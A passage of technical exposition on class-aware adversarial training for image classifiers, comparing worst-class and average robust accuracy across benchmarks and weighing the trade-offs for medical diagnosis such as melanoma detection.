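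Class-aware training sometimes raises accuracy on the worst class without a net loss on the others. On STL-10, a smaller set of natural photographs, CFOL raised worst-class accuracy from 5.9% to 12.3% and average accuracy from 36.9% to 37.6% under 20 steps of PGD. But class-aware training can also lower both. In Lee and colleagues' test on STL-10, WAT lowered worst-class accuracy from 7.7% to 6.7% and average accuracy from 31.4% to 27.0%. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* reports that CFOL lowered worst-class accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 35.8% to 32.8%, and average accuracy from 53.2% to 44.1%, under PGD.

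Pethick and colleagues reply to the objection by noting that the highest class loss is never below the average loss, so reducing the highest also limits the average. This limit is weak, because if the worst class has an accuracy of 32%, the average must be at least 32% but could still fall from 51% to 40%.

Li and Liu propose scoring a method by the relative gain in worst-class accuracy minus the relative loss in average accuracy. On CIFAR-10, WAT has a gain of 0.39 and a loss of 0.05, which gives a score of about 0.33 when calculated before rounding. The measure is unreliable when worst-class accuracy starts near zero. On CIFAR-100, where each class has 100 test images, one version of FRL raised worst-class accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 1% to 2%, while average accuracy fell from 24.9% to 22.4%. The worst-class gain amounts to one more correct image, but it produces a score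 of 0.90, far above any in the CIFAR-10 comparison.

Whether retraining is worthwhile for a hospital also depends on how common each disease is. Suppose a retrained classifier gains 9.2 points of robust accuracy on a disease that 5% of patients have, and loses 1.9 points on everyone else. For every 100 patients, the classifier under attack would correctly diagnose about 0.5 more with the disease and 1.8 fewer without it. Overall robust accuracy would fall by 1.3 points, so retraining would be worthwhile only if missing the disease were at least about four times as harmful as the other errors.

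A method that always helps the weakest class can take weight from a more dangerous one. On skin images, the weakest class might be dermatofibroma, which is harmless, and some of its added weight could come from melanoma. One remedy would be to multiply each class's loss by a harm weight before calculating the class weights, so that melanoma with a moderate loss could get more weight than dermatofibroma with a high loss. DAFA's transfers would need a similar check. If moles are the class that melanomas most resemble, the mole class would lose the most robustness, and more people with harmless moles might be sent for a biopsy after an attack.
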